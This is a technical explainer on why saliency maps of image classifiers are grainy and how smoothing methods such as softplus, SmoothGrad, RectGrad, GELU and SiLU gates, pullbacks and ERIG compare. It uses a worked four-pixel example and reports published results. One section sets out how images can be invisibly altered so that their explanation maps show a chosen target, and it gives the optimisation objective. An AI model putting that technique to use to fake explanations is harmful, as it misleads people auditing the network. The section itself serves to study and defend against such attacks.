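The sigmoid is a smoothed version of ReLU's derivative. In this role, as the softplus gate σ(βz), it stays close to 1 for large positive z, so strongly active units do not saturate. When the sigmoid is the activation function instead, its slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) falls towards zero for large positive and negative z.

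The table shows how β affects the map of the four-pixel network:

| Activation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 3.000 | 1.000 | −0.993 | −0.0001 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 2.946 | 0.982 | −0.622 | −0.538 |
| Softplus, β close to 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.053 | 0.018 | −0.235 | −0.393 |

With β = 10, the softplus map is almost the same as the ReLU map. With β = 1, pixel 1 is still the brightest, but pixel 4 is no longer black. As β approaches 0, every gate approaches 1/2, so the map approaches half the map of a network with no activation function. Too much smoothing therefore removes the gates' information about the image, and the map becomes the same for every image.

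Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues proved in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that softplus and SmoothGrad are closely related for a single unit. The softplus gate, σ(βz), is the cumulative probability of the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal. Averaging a ReLU gate over logistic noise in z therefore gives exactly the softplus gate, and normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β gives nearly the same result.

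The match between SmoothGrad and softplus differs from unit to unit, because pixel noise affects units with larger weights more. Units B and C are equally far from their boundaries, on opposite sides, so SmoothGrad gives them gates that add up to 1, such as 0.841 and 0.159. The softplus gates with β = 1 depend only on z and are 0.622 and 0.269. No such theorem exists for deep networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods gave visually similar maps.

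### Maps changed by tiny image alterations

Dombrowski and colleagues also showed how to alter an image invisibly so that its saliency map becomes almost any chosen picture. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. In another, the map displayed text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

Their program searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

|h(x′) − h_target|² + γ |g(x′) − g(x)|²

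where h is the map, g the network's output and γ a weight that balances the two aims. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output unchanged. The search follows the gradient of this expression, which requires the derivative of the map and so the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU that is zero wherever it exists. The researchers therefore used softplus during the search, raising β from 10 to 100 for most methods, and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

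They attacked six kinds of map for VGG-16, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The network's predicted class never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

Dombrowski and colleagues explained this with the geometry of the score. The images that share one score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. If a short move along the surface changes the direction of the gradient greatly, the surface must bend sharply. In a ReLU network, it consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. For a softplus network, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

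β × C × d

where d is the distance between the two images along the surface and C depends on the weights. Halving β therefore halves the limit, if C stays the same. This is only an upper bound, and d can be much longer than the straight-line distance between the images.

The gradient of a single unit depends on β in the same way. Bhusal and colleagues show that it changes by at most max|φ″| × |w|² times the distance the image moves. For softplus, φ″(z) is βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which is at most β/4. ReLU has no finite limit. When pixel 4 of the small network moves from 0.01 to −0.01, its ReLU derivative jumps from 0 to −2, while its softplus derivative at β = 1 moves only from −0.99 to −1.01.

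The proposed remedy, β-smoothing, keeps ReLU for prediction and uses softplus only to draw the map. Dombrowski and colleagues recommended a β of about 1. Lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one.

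Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, however, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. At small β, the gradient maps resembled those of guided backpropagation, the z⁺ version of LRP and PatternAttribution. Sixt and colleagues found a year later that these three methods largely ignore the network's later layers. The resemblance is a reason to test smoothed maps for class sensitivity, though it does not prove that β-smoothing has the same fault.

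Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) needed second derivatives in *H-Sets* to find groups of pixels that act together. They found that softplus produced noisy patterns, so they chose a different smooth approximation of ReLU.

### The choice of noise level

A smoothed map depends on how strong the smoothing is. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour analysed this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) by treating the score as a sum of waves. The high-frequency waves are the parts of the score that rise and fall quickly as a pixel's value changes.

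Suppose the score contains a term a sin(kx). Its derivative is ka cos(kx), so taking the gradient multiplies the wave's size by its frequency k. Averaging over normal noise then multiplies it by e^(−k²τ²/2), which suppresses fast waves. The combined factor,

k e^(−k²τ²/2)

is largest at k = 1/τ. SmoothGrad therefore emphasises a band of frequencies, and doubling the noise level halves the frequency at the centre of the band. The plain gradient has no such limit, so small but very fast waves can dominate it.

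The paper argues that maps of one image at two noise levels can contradict each other, particularly with a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. Users who choose the level that gives the most convincing picture may simply confirm what they expected to see. The paper proposes choosing the level by a fixed mathematical criterion or combining several levels. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) objects that earlier analyses assumed noise changes only the strength of a map at each location. WassersteinGrad, a method for weather forecasts, responds to this objection.

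### Irrelevant features and open gates

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suggested that noise arises when ReLU gates open for features that are irrelevant to the class. A gate opens whenever the pre-activation is positive, regardless of which feature the unit detects, so the backward signal can reach background pixels. This cause is unrelated to abrupt changes in the gradient.

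To test this, Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They covered the top left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not dark in the corner. The researchers concluded that the maps can be untruthful.

This conclusion is too strong. The patch is unrelated to the label, but a non-zero derivative correctly shows that the score responds to it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment to compare methods, they used the same patch in every image, so the training loss did not penalize sensitivity to changes there. The experiment is better evidence that the network fails to filter out irrelevant features than that the gradient misrepresents the network.

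A second experiment supports that reading. For 100 images, Kim and colleagues removed the outputs of hidden units located on either the object or the background. Removing those on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes much more than removing those on the background. Yet the layers seemed to pass on both kinds of feature about equally often, although the researchers judged this only by eye.

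Their solution, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, lets a backward signal R through a unit with output h only if

h × R > t

The product hR estimates how much the unit's output adds to the score. The threshold t is a chosen percentile of these products in each layer, and most of the experiments used the 98th. At t = 0, the condition is the same as in guided backpropagation, since hR is positive only if the gate is open and R is positive. In the four-pixel network, the products for A, B and C are 4, −0.5 and 0, so only A passes its signal on.

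For photographs of a butterfly, thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles gave almost identical maps, probably because most ReLU outputs are zero, which kept the threshold close to zero. Above the 95th percentile, the maps showed little more than the spots on the butterfly's wings.

Kim and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in the CIFAR-10 images with a constant and retrained the network. In one test they removed the pixels that a method rated highest, and in the other those it rated lowest. Lower scores are better in both:

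| Method | Highest-rated removed | Lowest-rated removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad did best, though only slightly in the first test. The gradient and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, even though SmoothGrad's maps look clearer than the gradient's. Like other retraining tests, these provide only indirect evidence about the original network. Kim and colleagues also reported that RectGrad's maps depend on the class, but Sixt and colleagues later included RectGrad among the methods that lose information from later layers.

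### Networks trained with smoother activations

If the network itself causes the grain, training it with a smoother activation function should reduce the grain even in the plain gradient. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*.

They measured grain by the expected frequency of a map. Frequency here refers to changes across the image, from broad patches at low frequencies to differences between neighbouring pixels at high ones. The calculation has three steps:

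1. Replace the values in the map by their ranks, so that its overall brightness has no effect.
2. Use a Fourier transform to find S(ω), the share of the map's power at each frequency ω, averaged over all directions.
3. Calculate the average frequency, EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

A grainier map has a higher expected frequency. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 images.

They trained networks with ReLU and with softplus at various values of β, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. They used Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) at two image sizes. With ten random starts for each dataset, the expected frequency rose on average with β, so it was higher when the activation was closer to ReLU.

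On Imagenette, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for softplus with β = 0.9 (both values multiplied by 10⁴). The smoother activation nearly halved the expected frequency with the same saliency method. Both maps are the exact gradients of their networks, so much of the grain in the ReLU map must come from the trained network and not from an error in the method.

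The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gates, because networks trained with different activation functions also have different weights. β-smoothing, which does not change the weights, also made maps visibly less noisy, so both the gates and the weights probably contribute.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, arguing that a score that changes sharply as pixel values change produces a map that changes sharply across the image. They model trained networks as kernel methods, which compute the score from the input's similarities to the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity function resembles one with a sharp peak, and smoothing the activation makes that function smoother.

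The argument assumes that neighbouring pixels have strongly correlated values, both in the image and in the features the network learns. Mehrpanah and colleagues do not prove this for the learned features, and they note that the assumption excludes sharp edges, which photographs often contain.

### The limits of the comparison

ReLU networks learned faster than the smooth ones, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a fixed validation accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 80% on Fashion MNIST. This made the networks comparable but left them far from fully trained. Bhusal and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and reached 96.3%, 90.9% and 89.9% on the same three datasets, although two of those networks had a more advanced architecture.

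When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit on Imagenette and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate. Maps from networks closer to ReLU still had more high-frequency power, but the trend was less clear. Some of the fine detail that makes ReLU maps grainy may therefore help the network classify images.

The main networks were plain stacks of convolutional layers. In separate tests, batch normalisation increased the high-frequency part of the maps considerably and skip connections increased it slightly, while depth had little effect. The results for depth and skip connections seem to conflict with those of Balduzzi and colleagues, who measured something different by comparing derivatives between inputs in untrained networks.

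Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them with attention, did not follow the predicted pattern. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one on Imagenette with ReLU and another with GELU, a smooth function similar in shape to ReLU. The plain gradient's expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, so GELU gave a slightly grainier map. The researchers concluded that the transformer's architecture affects the grain more than its activation function does.

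### The gap between the map and the network

Any method that smooths the map afterwards explains a slightly different function from the one the network computes. For SmoothGrad, that function is the average score over noisy copies of the image, and the average of the signed gradients estimates its gradient. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients does not give this estimate. For example, derivatives of 1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

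Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradient of the network and the gradient of the substitute function, added up over the data. For most methods nobody can write down the substitute, so they use the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map as an estimate. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For the Imagenette networks, the results, again multiplied by 10⁴, were:

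| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

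SmoothGrad reduced the ReLU map's expected frequency by about a quarter, but the map was still grainier than the softplus network's plain gradient. The softplus gradient was already fairly smooth, so SmoothGrad changed it little. SmoothGrad also had little effect on a pretrained vision transformer, where the expected frequency went from 0.222 to 0.221. In a pretrained ResNet-50, the expected frequency fell from 0.263 to 0.247.

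The zero gap for guided backpropagation in the softplus network probably comes from the software. Mehrpanah and colleagues used the Captum library, at least for their pretrained networks, and Captum's guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient when a network has no ReLU units.

A large gap shows that a map differs from the network's gradient, but the two can also differ when the gap is small. Turning a map upside down leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero even though the map highlights the wrong pixels. Integrated gradients has a gap of only 0.007 in the ReLU network, even though it averages gradients along a whole path and multiplies by pixel values. The measure can detect a loss of fine detail, but not whether the remaining detail is in the right place.

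The gap is also not always a defect. A user who wants to know how the score responds to a tiny change needs the plain gradient, including its grain. A user interested in brightness changes of about 10% may learn more from an average over such changes, provided the map comes with the noise level used.

### Grain and the training procedure

Training can also change how noisy a saliency map is while the activation function stays the same. Adversarial training uses images altered to increase the network's error, so that the network learns to resist small changes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this training in two-layer ReLU networks. When the network is very wide and the alterations are very small, adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives for all the pixels, which favours maps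 with most derivatives close to zero. Maps from ordinary training, which has no such penalty, were noisy.

Bhusal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks in larger networks. They measured how concentrated the maps were with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index of the plain gradient from 0.49 to 0.68 but reduced accuracy on normal images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps became more stable under noise in the image but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring the feature maps after the first block of layers, during both training and use, recovered some of this lost stability. The improvement was clear on Fashion MNIST but almost absent on CIFAR-10.

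## GELU and SiLU: smooth activations in current networks

Many current image networks already use smooth activation functions, usually GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) or SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, also called swish). In *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a return to smooth activations after years in which ReLU dominated. Their examples include vision transformers and image-generating diffusion models.

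In 2025 Mehrpanah and colleagues called ReLU networks the most common kind for visual data, while *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, calls smooth activations the norm in modern designs. Both can be true, because researchers still use many older networks. Of the six ImageNet classifiers in the November study, the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while another transformer, EVA-02, and the convolutional network EfficientNet use SiLU. ResNet101 uses ReLU, and MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

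Liu and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth with a smooth activation can approximate a function at the best possible rate, however smooth the function is. The rate is how quickly the error falls as weights are added, and it should be faster for smoother functions. Depth limits this rate in ReLU networks, so they must be deeper to reach the best rate for very smooth functions. The theorem concerns approximation accuracy, so the effect of smooth activations on saliency maps has to be worked out from the derivatives.

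### A gate and an extra term

Both functions multiply the pre-activation by a gate between 0 and 1:

SiLU(z) = z σ(z)

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

Here σ is the sigmoid and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. ReLU has the same form, z g(z), with a gate g(z) that is 0 or 1. The product rule gives the slope of any such function:

φ′(z) = g(z) + z g′(z)

For ReLU the second term is zero, because the gate is constant on either side of z = 0. The gates of SiLU and GELU change with z, so their slopes have both terms:

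SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z σ′(z)

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z n(z)

The function n(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the normal density, which is the slope of Φ.

The extra term has the same sign as z, so it raises the slope of an active unit and lowers the slope of a unit with a negative pre-activation. This takes the slopes slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, with SiLU's running from −0.10 to 1.10 and GELU's from −0.13 to 1.13. For large positive z, both slopes approach 1, so strongly active units do not saturate as sigmoid units do. For large negative z, both slopes approach 0, but GELU's does so much faster. At z = −4, the slope is −0.053 for SiLU and −0.0005 for GELU.

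SiLU's slope is zero at about z = −1.28, where 1 + z(1 − σ(z)) = 0, and negative below that. GELU's slope is negative below about z = −0.75. The two points are related because GELU(z) is close to z σ(1.702z), which is the SiLU curve shrunk by a factor of 1.702 along both axes, and −1.28 / 1.702 is about −0.75.

### The return of pixel 4

The pre-activations in the four-pixel network are still 4, 0.5 and −1, because the weights and the image are the same. The slopes are:

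| Unit | SiLU: gate + extra term | SiLU slope | GELU: gate + extra term | GELU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, z = 4 | 0.982 + 0.071 | 1.053 | 1.000 + 0.001 | 1.001 |
| B, z = 0.5 | 0.622 + 0.118 | 0.740 | 0.691 + 0.176 | 0.867 |
| C, z = −1 | 0.269 − 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.159 − 0.242 | −0.083 |

Putting them into (3φ′(4), φ′(4), −φ′(0.5), −2φ′(−1)) gives these maps:

| Activation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
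|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| SiLU | 3.158 | 1.053 | −0.740 | −0.145 |
| GELU | 3.002 | 1.001 | −0.867 | +0.167 |

The first three pixels are similar in all the maps. Pixel 4, which was black under ReLU, has small values of opposite sign under GELU and SiLU.

This happens because the two curves reach their lowest points at different values of z. Both functions are zero at z = 0, dip below zero for negative z and climb back towards zero as z becomes more negative. GELU reaches its lowest value, −0.170, at z = −0.75. Unit C's pre-activation is −1, to the left of that point. Brightening pixel 4 makes the pre-activation more negative, which moves the unit's output up towards zero and raises the score. SiLU's lowest point is further left, at z = −1.28, so the same change lowers the unit's output and the score.

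In the GELU version, raising pixel 4 from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the score by 0.0017, which matches the derivative of 0.167 and confirms its sign. A map of absolute values would hide the difference in sign between the two versions and show pixel 4 at about 5% of the brightness of pixel 1 in both.

The sign also depends on the image's brightness. Doubling every pixel moves unit C to −2, which is left of the lowest point of both curves. Pixel 4 then has a derivative of +0.182 with SiLU and +0.170 with GELU. The same doubling did not change the ReLU map.

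Smooth activations also remove the abrupt jumps between linear regions. When pixel 4 moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the GELU network's derivative with respect to it changes only from −0.97 to −1.03, whereas the ReLU network's derivative jumps. GELU and SiLU both have a slope of exactly 1/2 at z = 0, so no convention is needed to define the derivative there, and a black image gives the map (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1) with either function.

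### The gate without the extra term

Satkiewicz and colleagues, whose 2025 paper they revised in 2026, propose leaving out the extra term. Like Simonyan and colleagues, they start from the idea that the weights of a linear model explain its score. Any network without biases whose activations have the form z g(z) has a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, as a ReLU network does:

s = ν^T x, where ν = W_1^T G_1 W_2^T G_2 … W_L^T G_L v

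Each diagonal matrix G_l holds the gates g(z) of one layer, calculated for the current image. Satkiewicz and colleagues call ν the pullback and regard it as the weights that the network applies to this image. The gradient uses g(z) + z g′(z) instead of g(z), so it also includes how a small change in the image affects the gates.

The same principle applies to other parts of a transformer. In an attention layer, the program treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass and sends the signal only through the values being mixed. In layer normalisation, it treats the mean and the spread as constants. The pullback leaves out the term that biases add to the score.

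In the four-pixel network, the pullback is (2.946, 0.982, −0.622, −0.538) for SiLU and (3.000, 1.000, −0.691, −0.317) for GELU. The SiLU pullback equals the gradient of the softplus network with β = 1, since the derivative of softplus is then σ(z). The dot product of the GELU pullback and the pixel values is 3.495, the score of the GELU version. With the gradient in place of the pullback, the dot product is 3.652.

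The gate of an activation function is φ(z)/z, the same factor that Ancona and colleagues found in layer-wise relevance propagation. For a plain network of weighted sums and GELU units, pullback times input is therefore the basic version of that older method. That method's problem with the sigmoid doesn't arise with GELU and SiLU, because both are zero at z = 0 and their φ(z)/z stays between 0 and 1.

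### Softened ReLU gates

For ReLU and max pooling the pullback equals the gradient. To get a different map, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften these gates during the backward pass only. A ReLU unit multiplies the backward signal by

Φ(z / τ)

instead of 0 or 1. The temperature τ sets the width of the transition, and their standard value is 0.6. A max-pooling window divides the signal among its units in proportion to e^(z_i/τ), with τ = 0.3, instead of sending it all to the largest. If two units in a window have values of 1.0 and 0.9, they receive 58% and 42% of the signal.

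The map for the four-pixel ReLU network is then (3.000, 1.000, −0.798, −0.096). The forward pass still uses ReLU, so the network's predictions and pre-activations stay the same. In a deep network, replacing ReLU itself with softplus would change every layer's outputs and therefore the pre-activations of the layers above.

Satkiewicz and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the softening with a small example. Suppose a score is ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1), and x_2 is large. When x_1 is slightly above zero, both units are active and the gradient is (0, 1). When x_1 is slightly below zero, only the first unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1). A tiny change in the image can therefore make the first input appear in or disappear from the map. With softened gates, moving x_1 from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the map only from (0.49, 1) to (0.51, 1).

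Φ(z/τ) is the average gate over similar images, assuming a unit's pre-activation is normally distributed around z with standard deviation τ. SmoothGrad also averages over similar images, but it needs many backward passes to estimate its averages, while the softened pullback needs one. On a laptop graphics card, the softened pullback took 0.10 seconds for ten images with ResNet50, compared with 0.06 seconds for the plain gradient and 2.6 seconds for SmoothGrad.

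With several layers, this justification requires the pre-activations to vary independently of each other. A route through two units contributes the product of their gates. Suppose each gate is open for half of the similar images. If the gates are independent, both are open for a quarter of the images, which matches the product of the two averages. If they always open together, the correct average is a half, but the softened pullback still gives a quarter. Units that detect parts of the same object probably do vary together, so in a real network the softened pullback only roughly approximates the average. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider independence even less plausible in networks with attention and layer normalisation, so they leave the gates of those networks at their original width.

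### Tests on 1,000 photographs

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Two were ReLU networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, and the third was the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which uses GELU. They made the comparison in four kinds of map:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad
- FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the image
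- gradient ascent, which changes the image in five steps along the gradient and uses the total change as the map

With five measures, this made 60 comparisons. The researchers counted a difference only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero:

| Measure | What it tests | Pullback better | No clear difference | Pullback worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Error in predicting the score change when patches get random values | 12 | 0 | 0 |
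| Focus | Share of the attribution on the right photographs in a mosaic | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Max sensitivity | Largest change in the map after a slight change in the image | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between a patch's attribution and the effect of greying it out | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Whether pixels with larger attributions affect the score more | 5 | 2 | 5 |
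| Total | | 46 | 7 | 7 |

Some improvements were large. For the plain gradient of ResNet50, softening the gates reduced infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 and max sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.12. Others were tiny, such as a rise in focus from 0.551 to 0.554 for gradient ascent on PVT. The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so a few of the 53 clear differences could be due to chance.

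Five of the seven losses occurred with SmoothGrad or FusionGrad. These methods already average over noise, so softening the gates as well may remove useful detail. The other two occurred with PVT's plain gradient, where the pullback was slightly less stable and had a lower monotonicity correlation. PVT improved in 13 of 20 comparisons, while the two ReLU networks improved in 33 of 40.

The PVT results do not show how much the extra term in GELU's slope matters, because the pullback also ignores changes in the attention weights and the normalisation. Another test suggests that GELU's own gate may not be the best choice. When Satkiewicz and colleagues made the gate twice as steep, and so closer to ReLU's, the single-step pullback improved on four of the five measures and worsened only on infidelity. Making the gate half as steep worsened the results on all five.

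The best temperature for ReLU also depended on the measure. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 raised ResNet50's infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5, while raising it to 1 lowered both correlations. In VGG11, softening the max pooling made the map more stable but increased infidelity. Users have to choose how much smoothing to apply, as they do with SmoothGrad's noise level.

Infidelity and the two correlations also put the gradient at a disadvantage because they depend on large changes to parts of the image. A gradient that does poorly on them can still be accurate for small changes.

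### Class sensitivity

A sixth measure, not included in the 60 comparisons, compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. If the maps depend on the class, their correlation should be low. For gradient ascent, the average correlation was at most 0.006 in all three networks. The pullback version averaged 0.212 for ResNet50, 0.121 for PVT and 0.136 for VGG11. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the pullback reuses visual features that several classes share, which would partly justify the higher values.

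For single-step maps, the average correlation between two classes' maps is close to zero with both gradients and pullbacks because positive and negative correlations cancel, but the correlations vary more for pullbacks. In ResNet50, their standard deviation was 0.42 for the softened pullback and 0.23 for the gradient. Two classes' pullback maps were therefore often more alike, or closer to being sign-reversed copies of each other, than their gradient maps. A sign-reversed copy looks the same as the original when a program displays absolute values.

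This is much milder than the failure Sixt and colleagues found in methods with non-negative matrices. Their proof that the maps of all classes converge does not apply to the softened pullback because it keeps the signs of the weights.

Images made by ascent along the pullback are some evidence of class sensitivity. When Satkiewicz and colleagues took ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich, while gradient ascent with the same settings mostly produced noise. The pullback clearly contains features that the network associates with the class. But since following it can add an ostrich to any photograph, it shows what would raise the ostrich score, which may differ from what the network relied on in the original photograph.

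### A map that is no longer the derivative

The main objection to pullbacks is that they no longer give the derivative of the network's score. Mehrpanah and colleagues raise the same objection to smoothing methods in general with their concept of an explanation gap. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* cites Sixt and colleagues to warn that modified backward passes require careful interpretation, and uses exact gradients instead.

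In the GELU network, pixel 4 has a pullback of −0.317, which suggests that brightening the pixel lowers the score, but a slight brightening raises it, as the gradient's sign correctly indicates. Blacking out the pixel also raises the score, by 0.159. The pullback predicts this rise exactly (0.317 × 0.5), while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. The exact match depends on pixel 4 being the only input to its unit and on there being no bias.

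Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that the derivative is the wrong quantity to use if the aim is to generalise the weights of a linear model. They consider the weights the network applies to the current image the natural explanation, and how those weights would change with the image a separate matter. They also point out that their method does not change the network's predictions.

This reply works better for GELU than for ReLU. With GELU's original gates, the pullback times the pixel values adds up to the score, apart from biases. With softened ReLU gates, the sum can differ from the score, as in the four-pixel network, where the sum is 3.553 and the score is 3.5. The ReLU version therefore depends on the averaging argument and its assumption of independence.

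Requiring attributions to sum to the score is also a weak constraint when a layer multiplies two signals, as attention does. The product x_1 x_2 is the dot product of the input (x_1, x_2) with either (x_2, 0) or (0, x_1). The first choice gives all the credit to x_1, and the second gives it all to x_2. Treating the attention weights as constants is one such choice, and the network's output alone is not enough to justify it.

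### ReLU and smooth networks compared

The November 2026 study modifies integrated gradients and leaves the backward pass alone. As the image changes from black to the finished photograph, each step changes the score by some amount. Integrated gradients divides that amount roughly in proportion to the pixels' derivatives. The new method, ERIG, gives pixel i the share

e^(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j e^(g_j²/τ)

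where g_i is the pixel's derivative at that step. The temperature τ is 3 in most of the experiments. The larger it is, the more equal the shares.

To test stability, the researchers changed each of 100 ImageNet photographs slightly in 50 random ways and recorded the largest change in the map. The table shows the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, so lower values are better:

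| Network | Activation | Integrated gradients | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 1.1 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth | 23.1 | 2.2 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134.2 | 1.6 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 0.8 |

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* concludes that the gains do not depend on a particular activation function and are as large for the ReLU-based networks as for the smooth ones. The table supports this, with ERIG reducing the relative change by a factor of 28 in ResNet101 and by factors of 4 to 84 in the four smooth networks. The pattern was similar when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes to the image instead of choosing them at random.

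In the integrated gradients column, the two most unstable sets of maps came from EVA-02 and DeiT3, both of which have smooth activations. A smooth activation removes the jumps at ReLU boundaries, but it evidently does not guarantee a stable map, because the gradient can still change rapidly.

Part of ERIG's stability comes from spreading the attribution very evenly, because a nearly uniform map can't change much. At τ = 3, a pixel with a derivative of 0.2 gets a share only 1% larger than a pixel with a derivative of 0.1. The order of the pixels was still informative, since ERIG did about as well as the strongest competing method in tests that inserted or removed pixels by rank.

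The method's theoretical guarantee depends on the activation function because the proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. This assumption fails at ReLU boundaries. For ReLU networks, the paper therefore applies the proof to a smoothed copy of the network, which averages the output over normal noise added to the input. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of this copy. The guarantee covers this close approximation, but the method computes its maps from the original network.

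The six networks differ in architecture and training as well as activation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ReLU, GELU or SiLU. In a more direct test, Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function of a vision transformer. Their results suggested that the architecture affects the grain of the maps more than the activation does.
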